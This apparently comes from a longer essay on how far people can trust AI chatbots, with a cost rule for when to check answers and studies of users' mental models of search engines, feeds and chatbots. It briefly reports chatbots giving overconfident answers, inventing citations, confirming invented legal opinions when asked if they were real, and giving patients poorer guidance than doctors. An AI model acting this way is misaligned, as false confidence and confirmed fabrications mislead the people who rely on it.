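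**Plausibility of content.** Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. One answer said it was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who has never heard of the thesis can see that two of those names are wrong, so implausibility is a good reason to reject an answer. Magnus denies that plausibility is a reason to accept one. People usually signal whether they are guessing or asserting, but he holds that a chatbot's expressions of confidence vary independently of its claims. That claim is too strong for current models, which carry some usable signals of their own uncertainty, though Marchal and colleagues report that they still tend to be overconfident. Many errors also look plausible, such as a voter-registration deadline that is wrong by a week.

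Magnus uses **calibration** to mean testing a source on what one already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. (The word more often means how closely people's confidence in answers matches how often those answers are right.) When he asked ChatGPT about the thesis without any lead-in, it sensibly replied that it had no information. When he asked first about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic related to the thesis, it answered quite well. He then asked how the two were connected, and it produced several paragraphs that were often terrible. A reader who knew about inductive risk would have found the answer on that topic good and so believed the one about the connection.

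A human source's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the reader's does. A chatbot's reliability can drop sharply from one question to a similar one, and the earlier conversation can cause the drop. Search might well fix the answer in this example by finding the handful of papers, but even the best current models sometimes answer one version of an easy question correctly and fail a close variant. Testing works better when someone checks many answers of the same kind, as the boy did with famous people.

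**Sampling.** A reader can also consult several sources and believe what they agree on. Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves the reader little better off. He is mostly right about agreement, because developers train their models on overlapping text and the models may share mistakes, much like Goldman's experts who all repeat what their leader tells them. But disagreement can reveal that a chatbot's answers are guesses, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday.

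Magnus also wonders why someone who plans to consult traditional sources would use a chatbot first. One reason is that checking an answer is often quicker than finding it. He adds that other internet sources are more trustworthy, but this is no longer always true. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes a test that the American broadcaster NPR ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They asked about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and passed them on less often than search engines did, though the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

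### How often current chatbots are right

Magnus thinks a single percentage for how often chatbots are right would make no sense, because the figure depends on the chatbot, the date, the topic and the wording. Results from late 2026 support him, but they also show that researchers can measure reliability on a particular kind of question.

The best models answer easy questions correctly nearly every time. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra led on this measure with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's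 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

These figures probably understate how well chatbots do on easy written questions. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model had already failed. Even so, a chatbot that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 54% chance of answering 20 questions without a mistake.

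Practical questions with local or changing answers are harder. A study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested questions about how to vote in the American midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report on the study, 13.9% of the answers collected in October were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the choice of question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. (OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.)

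The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a similar weakness. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But several presented outdated rules as current, or described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In an earlier analysis, Full Fact (2026) asked models about fake content circulating online, and several repeated misinformation that the charity had already published articles correcting.

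Results are much worse on some other kinds of question. Randall (2026), in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*, reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. *ListQA* (2026) tests models on factual questions whose answers are lists. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from earlier in the year, scored 0.346 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items. Not every measure has improved steadily. NewsGuard's 2025 audit found that chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time, up from 18% a year before (NewsGuard, 2025).

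Citation errors are now less obvious than they were for the two lawyers. *BizSage* (2026), named after the research system it introduces, checked every reference in 20 literature surveys from each of several AI research systems. The BizSage system invented none of its 894 references, and two competitors invented five and two. But about 40% of the genuine references from one competitor came from unrelated fields. A genuine and relevant source may also fail to support the claim. Magesh and colleagues (discussed in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) found that three commercial legal research tools gave false or wrongly sourced answers to between 17% and 33% of queries, although the tools were built to draw on legal databases.

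Even a page that supports the claim can be a poor reason to believe it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard audit of 168 chatbot answers about elections. NewsGuard found that 48.2% of the answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

### Standards for a trustworthy chatbot

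Accuracy and real citations may not be enough to make a chatbot a good source. Karnatak and colleagues ask when a particular user has adequate grounds for relying on a particular answer. A person might accept a correct answer after weighing the evidence, or because accepting it was the easiest thing to do, and a study that only counts correct acceptances would treat the two alike. They propose three conditions that a system must meet in addition to being accurate:

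- *Epistemic humility* means signalling the limits of the system's competence in a way that the user can act on. ChatGPT failed this condition twice in the lawyers' case, first by presenting the invented opinions without a warning and then by confirming them.
- *Epistemic access* means that users can see what evidence supports a claim, judge how strong it is and challenge the answer. A link to a long judgment that does not support the claim gives little access, even though the judgment is real.
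- *Resistance to epistemic injustice* means not discounting people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. One benchmark presented the same 22 clinical cases as coming either from a patient or from a doctor, and five models gave the doctor fuller guidance. In its leading example, a psychiatrist received detailed advice on safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral.

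Karnatak and colleagues hold that a system cannot make up for failing one condition by doing very well on another. For example, excellent links do not make up for false confidence, because a reader who sees no sign of doubt has little reason to open them.

Marchal and colleagues at Google, who have more independent AI agents in mind, set three requirements. An agent should demonstrate competence, which includes keeping up as facts change. It should also be falsifiable, meaning that it lays out its evidence and reasoning so that others can show where it is wrong, and states what would overturn its conclusion. Finally, it should behave in ways that would count as intellectually virtuous in a person, such as admitting ignorance and revising mistaken claims. They judge this last requirement by what the system does, whether or not it has any real humility.

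Both proposals require visible limits and evidence that people can inspect, which the schoolgirl lacked. Neither gives a way to score a chatbot, and Karnatak and colleagues say theirs is not a measuring instrument. Both sets of conditions would also be too strict for everyday use. The boy who has checked dozens of answers about famous people seems entitled to believe the next one, even if it comes without a source or a statement of its limits. Karnatak and colleagues avoid this problem by confining their framework mainly to high-stakes professional work, where more caution makes sense.

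### A rule for when to check

How much caution makes sense depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of checking it, with *L* and *c* in the same units. Someone who acts without checking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *L*. Someone who checks pays *c* and, if the check always catches the error, loses nothing more. So it is worth checking when

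(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that *p* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.2. If the answer only settles an argument over dinner, with *L* = 1, the expected loss is 0.05. That is less than *c*, so the diners may as well believe the answer without checking it. If the answer is a medicine dose, with *L* = 100, the expected loss is 5, which is 25 times *c*. The chatbot is equally reliable in both cases, and the user may be equally confident in both answers, but she should check the dose before acting on it.

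The rule also implies that checking stops being worthwhile once reliability reaches 1 − *c*/*L*. This threshold is 80% for the trivial fact and 99.8% for the dose. Even on easy questions, the best models reach only 98%, well below the threshold for the dose.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of them, it is worth making when *d* × (1 − *p*) × *L* exceeds *c*. When the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether its cases were real, *d* was zero, so the check was worthless. Searching a court database would have caught every invented case. Under the standards that Karnatak and colleagues propose, well-placed warnings would help users estimate *p* for a particular answer, and links to the exact supporting passage would lower *c*.

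*p* is the hardest number to estimate, and an average over all questions is a poor substitute. In an invented example, nine in ten of a pupil's questions are about standard school facts, on which her chatbot is right 99% of the time, and the rest are about local history, on which it is right 60% of the time. Overall it is right about 95% of the time. If the harm from a mistake in her homework is 2 and the effort of a check is 0.2, the average gives an expected loss of 0.1 per question, so she would never check anything. But the expected loss is 0.02 for a question about school facts and 0.8 for one about local history, so she should check only the answers about local history.

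Chatbots' actual reliability is uneven in a similar way. The Open Data Institute (ODI) tested 11 models with over 22,000 questions about British government services and concluded that high variance and "long tails" undermine trust. The kinds of question also have to be fairly narrow, because a chatbot can be good at explaining how elections work but bad at giving this year's registration deadline. For the voter, the relevant error rate is closer to the 5.9% of answers that could mislead than to the 13.9% with any inaccuracy, because *L* is the loss from errors that affect what she does.

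Few users have figures like these, so most rely on their idea of what the chatbot is doing. The schoolgirl thinks it looks things up in books. She therefore considers a railway's opening date as reliable as Einstein's birthday, since both are in a book somewhere, and a precise date with a title attached even more reliable. She will put *p* near 0.99 for both and check neither. Someone who thinks of the chatbot as a knowledgeable person may expect it to hesitate when it is unsure, and so raise *p* whenever the wording is confident. Someone who thinks of it as a calculator may put *p* close to 1 for everything, including rules that changed last month.

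A theory can also make *p* too low. A pupil who thinks that chatbots are "just autocomplete" might give a chatbot's answer for the boiling point of water a 50% chance of being right. With *L* = 1 and *c* = 0.2, she will look it up, even though the expected loss is really about 0.01, well below *c*. If she does this with every answer, she will soon decide that chatbots are useless.

False theories can also distort the estimate of *d*. If the schoolgirl doubted the answer about the railway, she might type "Are you sure?", imagining that this makes the chatbot look in the book again. Unless the chatbot runs a search, it has no book to consult, and its reply comes from the same model that produced the wrong date.

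## Finding out how people think search engines and feeds work

It is hard to find out someone's theory of a system by asking "How does it work?" People who have never thought about it may invent an answer on the spot, and others may rely on a theory every day without ever having put it into words. Researchers studying search engines and social media feeds met this problem before chatbots were common and developed several less direct methods. They watch what people do, or ask them to draw the system, compare it with something familiar, or plan how to change what it shows them.

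### Reordering search results in secret

A researcher can test whether people trust a ranking by changing it without telling them. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, in *In Google we trust* (2007), did this with students at Cornell University, who answered ten questions using Google while a device tracked their eye movements. *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. The students had to find either a page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, or a fact, such as who discovered the first modern antibiotic.

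The students typed their own queries, but software intercepted Google's results before they appeared on the screen. One group saw them in Google's order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. The researchers asked afterwards, and none of the students had suspected anything.

Eye tracking can show whether people click the first result only because they never look at the second. In an earlier round with unaltered results, students looked at the top two almost equally often but clicked the first far more. The first result might still have usually been better, so separate judges compared how promising the results' titles and extracts looked. The table combines Joachims and colleagues' counts for the normal and swapped groups. It includes only pages on which a student clicked exactly one of the top two results.

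| Judges' view of the top two | Clicked the first | Clicked the second |
|---|---|---|
| First more relevant | 34 | 2 |
| Equally relevant | 20 | 4 |
| Second more relevant | 15 | 9 |

Relevance mattered, since the first result's share of the clicks fell from 94% in the top row to 63% in the bottom row. But if students had gone by relevance alone, they would have split about evenly in the middle row and mostly clicked the second result in the bottom row.

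On the unaltered pages where the judges preferred one of the top two results, they preferred the one Google ranked first 36 times out of 56, or 64%. Rank was therefore a useful but fairly weak clue to which of the two was better, and the students relied on it heavily.

The students who saw reversed pages behaved as if something was wrong, though they did not guess what. They looked at more results, and the average position of their clicks moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. Their extra care did not fully make up for the bad ranking. Among clicks on the top five positions, they chose results that the judges considered less relevant than those other students chose.

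Clicks and eye movements don't show why someone chose a result. A student might click the first one because she believes Google puts the best page there, out of habit, or because trying a page takes little effort when she can go straight back. She might also open a page without believing what it says. The experiment was small, with usable eye recordings from only 16 students across the three groups. Each student contributed several clicks, so the table contains less independent evidence than its totals suggest.

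Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in 2016 with 25 students in Germany (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). When the results were in Google's order, up to 80% of first clicks went to the top one. When the order was reversed, about half went to that same result, now at the bottom of the page. Joachims described a different outcome in the Cornell experiment, telling The Cornell Daily Sun that "link number one still got the most clicks" even on the altered pages (*Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google*, 2007).

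Schultheiß and colleagues concluded that a result's position mainly affects where people look, while its relevance mainly affects what they click. But position also affected clicks. No student clicked any of Google's last five results when they were in their usual place, but some did when those results were at the top.

It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the two experiments comes from better searching habits. Most of the German students were studying library and information science or a related subject, and may have taken courses on web searching. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves, after each task. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this better than using outside judges, but by then the students knew which page had contained the answer, and might have rated it as more relevant than it had first looked. Two other research groups they mention, Keane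 and colleagues and Bar-Ilan and colleagues, got results closer to Pan's. The safest conclusion is that rank influences people's choices even when they also pay attention to content, and that the size of the effect depends on who they are.

This influence can keep people from finding the answer. Guan and Cutrell (2007), in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, placed the result that people needed at different positions on the first page. When it was lower on the page, people searched for longer and found it less often, especially when they were looking for a fact.

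### Watching students choose their sources

People's reasons are easier to learn if they talk while they search. In *Trust Online*, Hargittai, Fullerton and colleagues (2010) surveyed 1,060 first-year students at the University of Illinois, Chicago, then watched 102 of them, aged 18 and 19, search the web. A researcher sat beside each student and read out a dozen tasks, such as finding a map of Darwin's voyage or information about emergency contraception. The students could use any site and take as long as they liked, and the researcher encouraged them to think aloud. The students did not know the study was about trust.

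Over a quarter of the students mentioned choosing a site because it was the first result. When a researcher asked one of them what site she was using, she said she didn't know, it was the first thing that had come up. She seems to have regarded the search engine as the source of the information. The true share who relied on rank may well be higher, because people don't mention every reason they have.

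Watching the students also revealed a gap between what they reported and what they did. In the survey, the same 102 students rated how often they checked who a site's author was at 3.3 on average, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). During the tasks, about 10% mentioned an author or the author's credentials. None of them verified the author's identity or qualifications, including students who said aloud that they ought to.

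The gap is striking, but the comparison is imperfect because the survey question was about schoolwork and most of the tasks were not. Students have less reason to check an answer they know nobody will grade. But sitting next to a researcher probably makes people more careful than they are at home.

Besides rank, students relied on names they recognised, and 98% of them mentioned a brand at some point. Several trusted Encarta, Microsoft's encyclopedia, as soon as they saw its name. They were more divided about Wikipedia. One student called it "pretty much credible", while another pointed out that anybody could write things there and that it was worth looking further. The second student used her theory of how Wikipedia produces its articles to decide how far to trust them. Hargittai and colleagues quote many students praising Google, but none explaining how it ranks results.

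### How rank becomes a sign of truth

These students seem to have relied on the theory that the top result is the best one, which works well for many searches. Someone who types the name of a zoo usually wants the zoo's homepage, and if that comes first, the top result is the best one.

The theory goes wrong when people take "best" to mean the most accurate page instead of the most relevant one. Suppose the schoolgirl had searched the web for the date when the railway reached her town. A page about the railway's arrival would be highly relevant, but it could still give the wrong year. If she thought the search engine had already picked the most accurate page, she would see no reason to check who wrote it.

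Search engines use some signals associated with quality, but Schultheiß and colleagues note that the engines' measure of credibility is based mostly on popularity data. Links from other sites and users' clicks both affect the ranking, and companies pay specialists to move their pages up. Popularity is some evidence that people found a page useful, but many of them could not have told whether it was accurate.

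Clicks are also poor evidence of independent approval. If people click a page because it is at the top, and the search engine keeps it there because they click, a thousand clicks may reflect very few separate judgements. As Goldman argues about experts, extra voices add little evidence when they repeat one another. Joachims and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for search engines. When someone skips the first result and clicks the third, they have gone against the ranking, so the click is some evidence that they prefer the third. Such comparisons matched the judges' preferences about 80% of the time or more.

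Many people also didn't know that companies could pay to put a page at the top. Hargittai and colleagues mention a 2005 survey for the Pew Internet & American Life Project in which 68% of American internet users called search engines a fair and unbiased source of information. Only 38% knew that some results were paid for. Of those, 47%, or about 18% of all users, said they could always tell which results these were. Someone who doesn't know that results can be paid for will take an advertisement's position as another sign of quality.

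### Having people draw the system

A drawing can show parts of a mental model that a person would leave out of an explanation. To draw what happens after someone presses Enter, a child has to decide whether there is a person in the picture, where the pages are and what happens to the question on the way. Kodama, St. Jean and colleagues (2017), in *There’s a Creepy Guy on the Other End at Google!*, used a drawing activity to learn how middle-school students pictured Google. Judging from the title, at least one student imagined a man at the other end. Kodama and colleagues argue that young people who understand Google better will write better queries and assess the results better.

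A child's drawing of a man at a desk is hard to interpret by itself. The child may believe that an employee reads each question, or may find a man easier to draw than a computer program. Children also borrow images they have seen, such as a magnifying glass, without meaning anything by them. And a child who draws badly may still understand the system well.

Researchers usually get round this by combining methods. Zhang, in *Undergraduate Students' Mental Models of the Web as an Information Retrieval System*, used a questionnaire, an interview, a drawing and observation with the same group of students. An interviewer can point at the man in a child's drawing and ask whether he is there at night, or how he answers thousands of people at once. If the child says that he is really a computer, the man was only a way of drawing it, but if she says that there must be lots of men, he is part of her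 theory.

Even a carefully explained drawing may have little to do with how the child decides what to believe. She might draw an accurate diagram of web pages and links and still accept the first result every time.

### Showing people what a feed has hidden

People know that a search engine selects its results, but many users of a social media feed don't know that anything selects what they see. Facebook's News Feed shows only some of what a user's friends and followed pages post, and doesn't indicate where it has left something out. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, studied how people understood this selection. They recruited 40 Facebook users aged 18 to 64, choosing them to roughly resemble the American population in gender, age, race and income.

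The researchers began without mentioning that the feed selects posts. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted something visible to all her friends, then asked whether it would appear in the participant's own feed. This is a good question because it calls for a prediction, which people can make without knowing the word "algorithm". Of the 40 participants, 25 thought that every such post would appear. They attributed any missed posts to scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely.

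The researchers then opened FeedVis, a program they had built to show how the feed had filtered posts. One column showed everything the participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week, and the other showed only the posts that had reached the participant's feed. Many of the 25 participants were astonished by how much longer the first column was.

Some participants had drawn conclusions about their friends from the missing posts. Seven had assumed that certain friends just didn't post, and a few thought that a friend had left Facebook. One had never seen a friend's posts and had concluded that the two of them weren't really close. These people had a theory that the feed showed everything, although they had never thought of it as a theory, so they attributed the posts the feed left out to their friends' behaviour.

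The participants who knew that Facebook selected posts for their feed had not been members for noticeably longer than the others, and did not have noticeably more friends. They visited more often, about 27 times a day on average compared with 7, and all of them had tried adjusting what their feed showed. Most had noticed that some friends appeared much more than others, while others in this group reasoned that the feed could not possibly show everything from so many people. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the selection, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached.

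Eslami and colleagues take this to mean that people need active engagement or outside information to discover the algorithm. That is plausible, but awareness could also cause the engagement, since someone who already knows that a feed is selective has more reason to adjust its settings.

People's first reactions to FeedVis often differed from their later opinions. Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry about missing posts, but more than half of the 40 came to appreciate the selection once they saw how dull many of the hidden posts were. The results also depended on what the researchers asked about. Participants moved 43% of their friends to a different group when sorting them by how much of each one they wanted to see, but only 17% of posts when sorting those into shown and hidden. The first task alone would have suggested that people were much unhappier with the feed.

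Two to six months later, 30 of the participants answered a follow-up email. Most said they had changed how they used Facebook, for instance by sorting posts by date or "liking" things more carefully. Six were less satisfied with the feed than before, and one had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. These findings are self-reported and come only from participants who chose to reply.

This method is harder to use on TikTok. FeedVis could display everything Facebook might have shown someone because their friends post a limited amount in a week. TikTok chooses largely from strangers' videos, so the column of hidden posts would contain almost everything on the platform. An interviewer could still ask a 14-year-old to predict what will appear next if he watches a football video to the end, and what would change if his sister borrowed the phone for an hour. His answers would indicate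 whether he thinks the feed responds to what he watches, what is popular or who he is.

### Separating the theories people state from those they use

*First I “like” it, then I hide it*, a later paper from the same project, describes interviews with 40 Facebook users before, during and after they saw alternative displays of their feeds. The displays contained "seams", the researchers' term for visible hints about what the system is doing. With these hints, people quickly came up with theories about how posts were selected, and the researchers identified ten.

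Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists users' theories about how the feed works. According to the Personal Engagement Theory, the more someone interacts with a friend, the more of that friend's posts they will see. Under the Global Popularity Theory, posts with many likes and comments reach more people. Under the Format Theory, the type of post affects how many people see it, and one participant was convinced that plain text reached more people than a photo or video. Believers in the Eye of Providence Theory thought Facebook was powerful, perceptive and ultimately unknowable. One of them noticed many liberal posts in his feed and inferred that Facebook had worked out his politics.

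The researchers then asked participants to apply their theories by planning how to change what their feeds showed. Participants used only two of the ten theories: the Personal Engagement Theory and the Control Panel Theory, the theory that the feed follows the user's settings and earlier choices to hide things. Eight participants could not think of any way to change their feeds.

If the researchers had stopped at listing folk theories, they would have credited people with theories that did not guide any of their plans. But a theory that doesn't help with this task may still affect what people do elsewhere. For example, the idea that Facebook is an all-seeing eye is of little use here, but it could easily make a person more careful about what she posts.

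People also act on false theories. Eslami and colleagues mention teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured posts containing commercial words. Other users blocked new mothers because they thought these women posted too many baby photos. In fact, the photos appeared so often because other people liked them.

A false theory can still work well. Quartz describes a 1986 study by Willett Kempton of how people think about home thermostats. Some people correctly treat a thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature, while others treat it as a valve, so that turning it further makes more heat flow. The valve theory is wrong, but people who hold it sometimes use less energy. A researcher therefore needs to record separately whether a theory is true, whether its holder acts on it and whether acting on it turns out well.

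Another problem with the hints is that someone who has just seen her hidden posts may form a theory in the laboratory that she never held at home. These researchers interviewed people before revealing the posts, so they had earlier answers to compare with the later ones.

### Collecting metaphors and public complaints

Long interviews reach only a few dozen people. *What's the Folk Theory* (French and Hancock, 2017) reports three larger studies of the metaphors people use for Facebook's News Feed and for Twitter. The first collected metaphors from 3,375 people. The second, with 1,547 people, used factor analysis to combine the metaphors into underlying folk theories, and the third repeated this with 1,597 more.

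Factor analysis identifies items that tend to go together in people's answers. Suppose that people who think "a newspaper editor" describes a feed well also tend to choose "a museum curator", while a different set of people choose "a spy" and "a stalker". The analysis would put the first two metaphors in one group and the other two in another. This would suggest one theory about careful selection and another about surveillance, without anyone having to state either theory in full.

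Metaphors are quick to collect and can express an attitude that a diagram would leave out. But two people can mean different things by the same metaphor. One may call the feed an editor because it picks out what matters, and another because it hides things from her. Metaphors also lead to few definite predictions, so a survey that collects them can show which ideas are common but not how people would act on them.

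Researchers can also infer people's theories from their public posts. When reports in February 2016 suggested that Twitter would begin ordering posts by algorithm, users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter. Such posts are useful because no interviewer prompted them. A user who complains that an algorithm will bury her posts under those of celebrities shows that she expects it to favour popularity. But contented users seldom join a protest, and people who do may exaggerate or repeat a slogan. Posts written before a change also describe fears about a system that people have not yet used.

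Researchers have not settled on one best method. The panel *The Algorithm and the User* described the study of folk theories as still new, with its methods and interpretation open to debate. The methods above answer different questions, so a researcher who wants to know both what people believe and whether they act on it will need at least two.

### What search engines and feeds teach people to ask

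People's theories of search engines are mostly about whether the results are good. The students Hargittai and colleagues watched called Google the best search engine and moved on to the answer. Theories of feeds are more often about why the system is showing something to them in particular. Participants in the Facebook studies wondered what the company knew about them, whether it was experimenting on them and what right it had to choose.

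The difference probably comes from how people use search engines and feeds. Someone who searches has a question and often learns whether the answer was right, for example when the bus arrives or the shop turns out to be closed. Someone who opens a feed hasn't asked anything, so they have no right answer to compare the posts with. They notice that the posts suit or annoy them, and look for a reason in their own behaviour or the company's motives.

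A person who thinks only about quality may not consider that a company has paid for the first search result. Someone who thinks only about motives can become suspicious of a feed without getting better at judging whether its posts are true. Both quality and motives matter for a chatbot, which answers questions like a search engine and can adapt to its user like a feed.

### AI summaries at the top of the results

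Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above the first result. If people believe that the top result is the best, they may trust the summary above it too. They would have little reason to, since these summaries did worse than chatbots in the NPR and NewsGuard test of false stories from 2026.

A summary can also mislead people before they open any page, because it gives the answer on the results page. With a list of links, a person must open a page before she can rely on it, and there she may notice an odd author or an old date. A summary may have links beside it, but the Copilot users whom Seymour and colleagues watched usually felt no need to open the links they were given. Copilot is a chatbot in a browser, so people may treat a summary on a results page differently, though the two look much alike.

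Researchers who study summaries can't rely on clicks as Pan and colleagues did, because someone who reads a summary and closes the page may have believed it, rejected it or lost interest. Researchers could still adapt the older experiment by showing the same summary above the results to one group and below them to another, and making it contradict the first result for half of each group. They could then ask people what the answer was, how sure they were and where they thought the summary came from. The responses would show whether the summary's position changed what people believed, and whether they thought of it as a search result, a quotation from a page or a statement by Google.

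### A short interview

An interviewer can combine these methods in an interview of about fifteen minutes. The version below is for a teenager who uses a search engine, with the railway as the example. The interviewer should avoid words such as "algorithm" and "ranking" until the teenager uses them, since even a small hint can prompt the teenager to form a new theory.

1. **Ask for a prediction.** "Two websites give different dates for when the railway came here. Which one will the search engine put first? How sure are you, from 0 to 100, that the first one will be right?" This comes before everything else because the later steps may change what the teenager thinks.
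2. **Ask for a drawing or an analogy.** "Draw what happens between pressing Enter and seeing the results." The interviewer then has the teenager follow the railway question through the picture. Someone who dislikes drawing can finish the sentence "It's a bit like...", and then say in what way it is different.
3. **Show an error and ask for an explanation.** The interviewer shows a first result with the wrong date next to the county archive's record. "How do you think this page ended up first?" One teenager may say that someone at Google forgot to check it, another that lots of people clicked on it, and a third that the owner paid.
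4. **Ask for a revised prediction.** The new question should be one on which the possible theories disagree. "Suppose a thousand more people click on the page with the wrong date. Will it move up, move down or stay where it is?" Someone who believes that employees check the pages should expect the clicks to make little difference, while someone who believes in popularity should expect the page to stay on top. The interviewer then describes a new search and asks again how sure the teenager is that the first result will be right.

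Suppose a girl says in the third step that pages come first because people click on them, but is still 95% sure that the next top result will be accurate. She may think that popular pages are nearly always right, or she may have just made up the explanation and still be relying on something else. The interviewer can find out which by asking her to name a popular page that is wrong and to say what the search engine would do with it.

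## Identifying what people believe about chatbots

The four-step interview also works for chatbots, though the answers are likely to vary more. A search engine shows a list of pages and a feed shows posts that people wrote, but a chatbot often shows only its answer, so users have to get their theories from elsewhere. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups of lay users, who interpreted terms such as "machine learning", drew conclusions from their own use of chatbots, and compared chatbots with familiar objects.

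Terminology, early experience and analogies can all mislead people about chatbots. The term "machine learning" can suggest that a chatbot learns from every conversation. Someone whose first ten questions were easy, and were answered correctly, may conclude that the chatbot is always right. Comparing a chatbot to a library can imply that it has a catalogue and a librarian, but a language model has neither.

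### A database or search engine

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it answers a question. The blog post *How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports the results, using the data they released. The most common choice, at 45%, was "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the answer the post counts as correct, that the system guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer.

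Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing next-word prediction and 44% choosing the database. A correct answer looks the same whether the system retrieved it or generated it, so someone can read thousands of answers without finding out which happened. Frequent users did better, however, on a separate question about how AI systems learn to write.

The 45% probably includes some people who were half right. Respondents had to choose one of four answers, none of which mentioned searching the web. Someone who had watched ChatGPT run a search would most likely have picked the database answer. People can also think that chatbots retrieve answers without grouping them with search engines. In *What do Americans think AI is?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 American adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only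 3% named search engines.

Some products encourage the theory. Before Copilot answers, it displays messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho", and its users echoed these messages when they explained to Seymour and colleagues how it worked. The users were roughly right, since Copilot does search, but they meant different things by "it searches". Most participants thought that Copilot chose information by popularity, which one took to mean the top five results in Google, another the pages with the most clicks, and another the points that most sources made. A fourth thought that Copilot learned from other users' verdicts on its earlier answers.

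These beliefs lead to different expectations about accuracy. A person who thinks Copilot repeats what most sources agree on has a reason to trust it more about honey, which thousands of pages discuss, than about a branch line that only two pages mention. A person who thinks it takes the top five results has no such reason.

These beliefs all assume that the answer already exists somewhere and the system fetches it. Many participants therefore expected the same question to get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. In fact, Copilot chooses its words partly at random, so its answer can change even when its sources don't. Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot didn't give them what they wanted, and thought a better prompt would have worked. That makes sense in a library, where the book may be on the shelf but the reader has asked for it badly.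 If a model was never given the fact, though, a better prompt may only produce a more detailed invention, and a user who blames her prompt will not lower her opinion of the chatbot.

*Where Information Comes From*, by the Center for News, Technology and Innovation, found similar beliefs in interviews with adults in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly. One Indian interviewee described chatbots as "nothing but a library" that picks up information stored by humans. Most interviewees in both countries treated links as proof of accuracy. One American saw no need to check the links because "you can always double check if you want to".

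### A program that follows written rules

A third of the people in the Searchlight survey thought AI systems could write because "programmers wrote down rules for how to write". Slightly more, 39%, chose the most accurate answer, that the systems had read huge amounts of text. Older people tended to choose the answer about programmers, and members of Generation Z were the most likely to choose the accurate one. Perhaps people reason from the software they are used to. Telephone menus follow a script, as did many of the customer-service bots that came before ChatGPT.

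Another 23% thought that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. This exaggerates a real practice, in which developers train models on example answers that people have written.

Real rules also operate around the model. Lin describes how filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite the official DeepSeek-R1 app's answers on politically sensitive topics, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. A user who rewords a question five times and gets the same refusal may have run into one of these filters. But the filters account for only part of the censorship. The rest is in the model's weights, and outside groups have reduced it by training the model further or by editing the weights.

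Someone who thinks that programmers wrote a chatbot's answers may assume that a person has checked them. She may also expect errors to behave like software bugs, so that a wrong answer stays wrong until somebody fixes it and a question answered correctly once will be answered correctly again. One successful test would then seem enough to show that the chatbot can be trusted on that question.

The theory can also lead people to trust chatbots too little. If a chatbot could do only what its programmers had foreseen, it would be no help with a question nobody had asked before. A pupil who believes this might ignore a good explanation of an unusual mistake in her algebra.

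### A neutral and objective machine

Some people trust chatbots because they think chatbots are unbiased. An American interviewee told CNTI that chatbots "don't have an opinion" and so cannot give biased information. Many of the Indian interviewees used them to get away from bias in the mainstream media, and one chose Perplexity, an AI search service, to avoid "one-sided opinions" from officials and news channels. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) reports the same belief in a study of 24 adults who used generative AI for emotional support at least once a week. Some participants called it objective but did not explain why, except that some mentioned that it isn't human.

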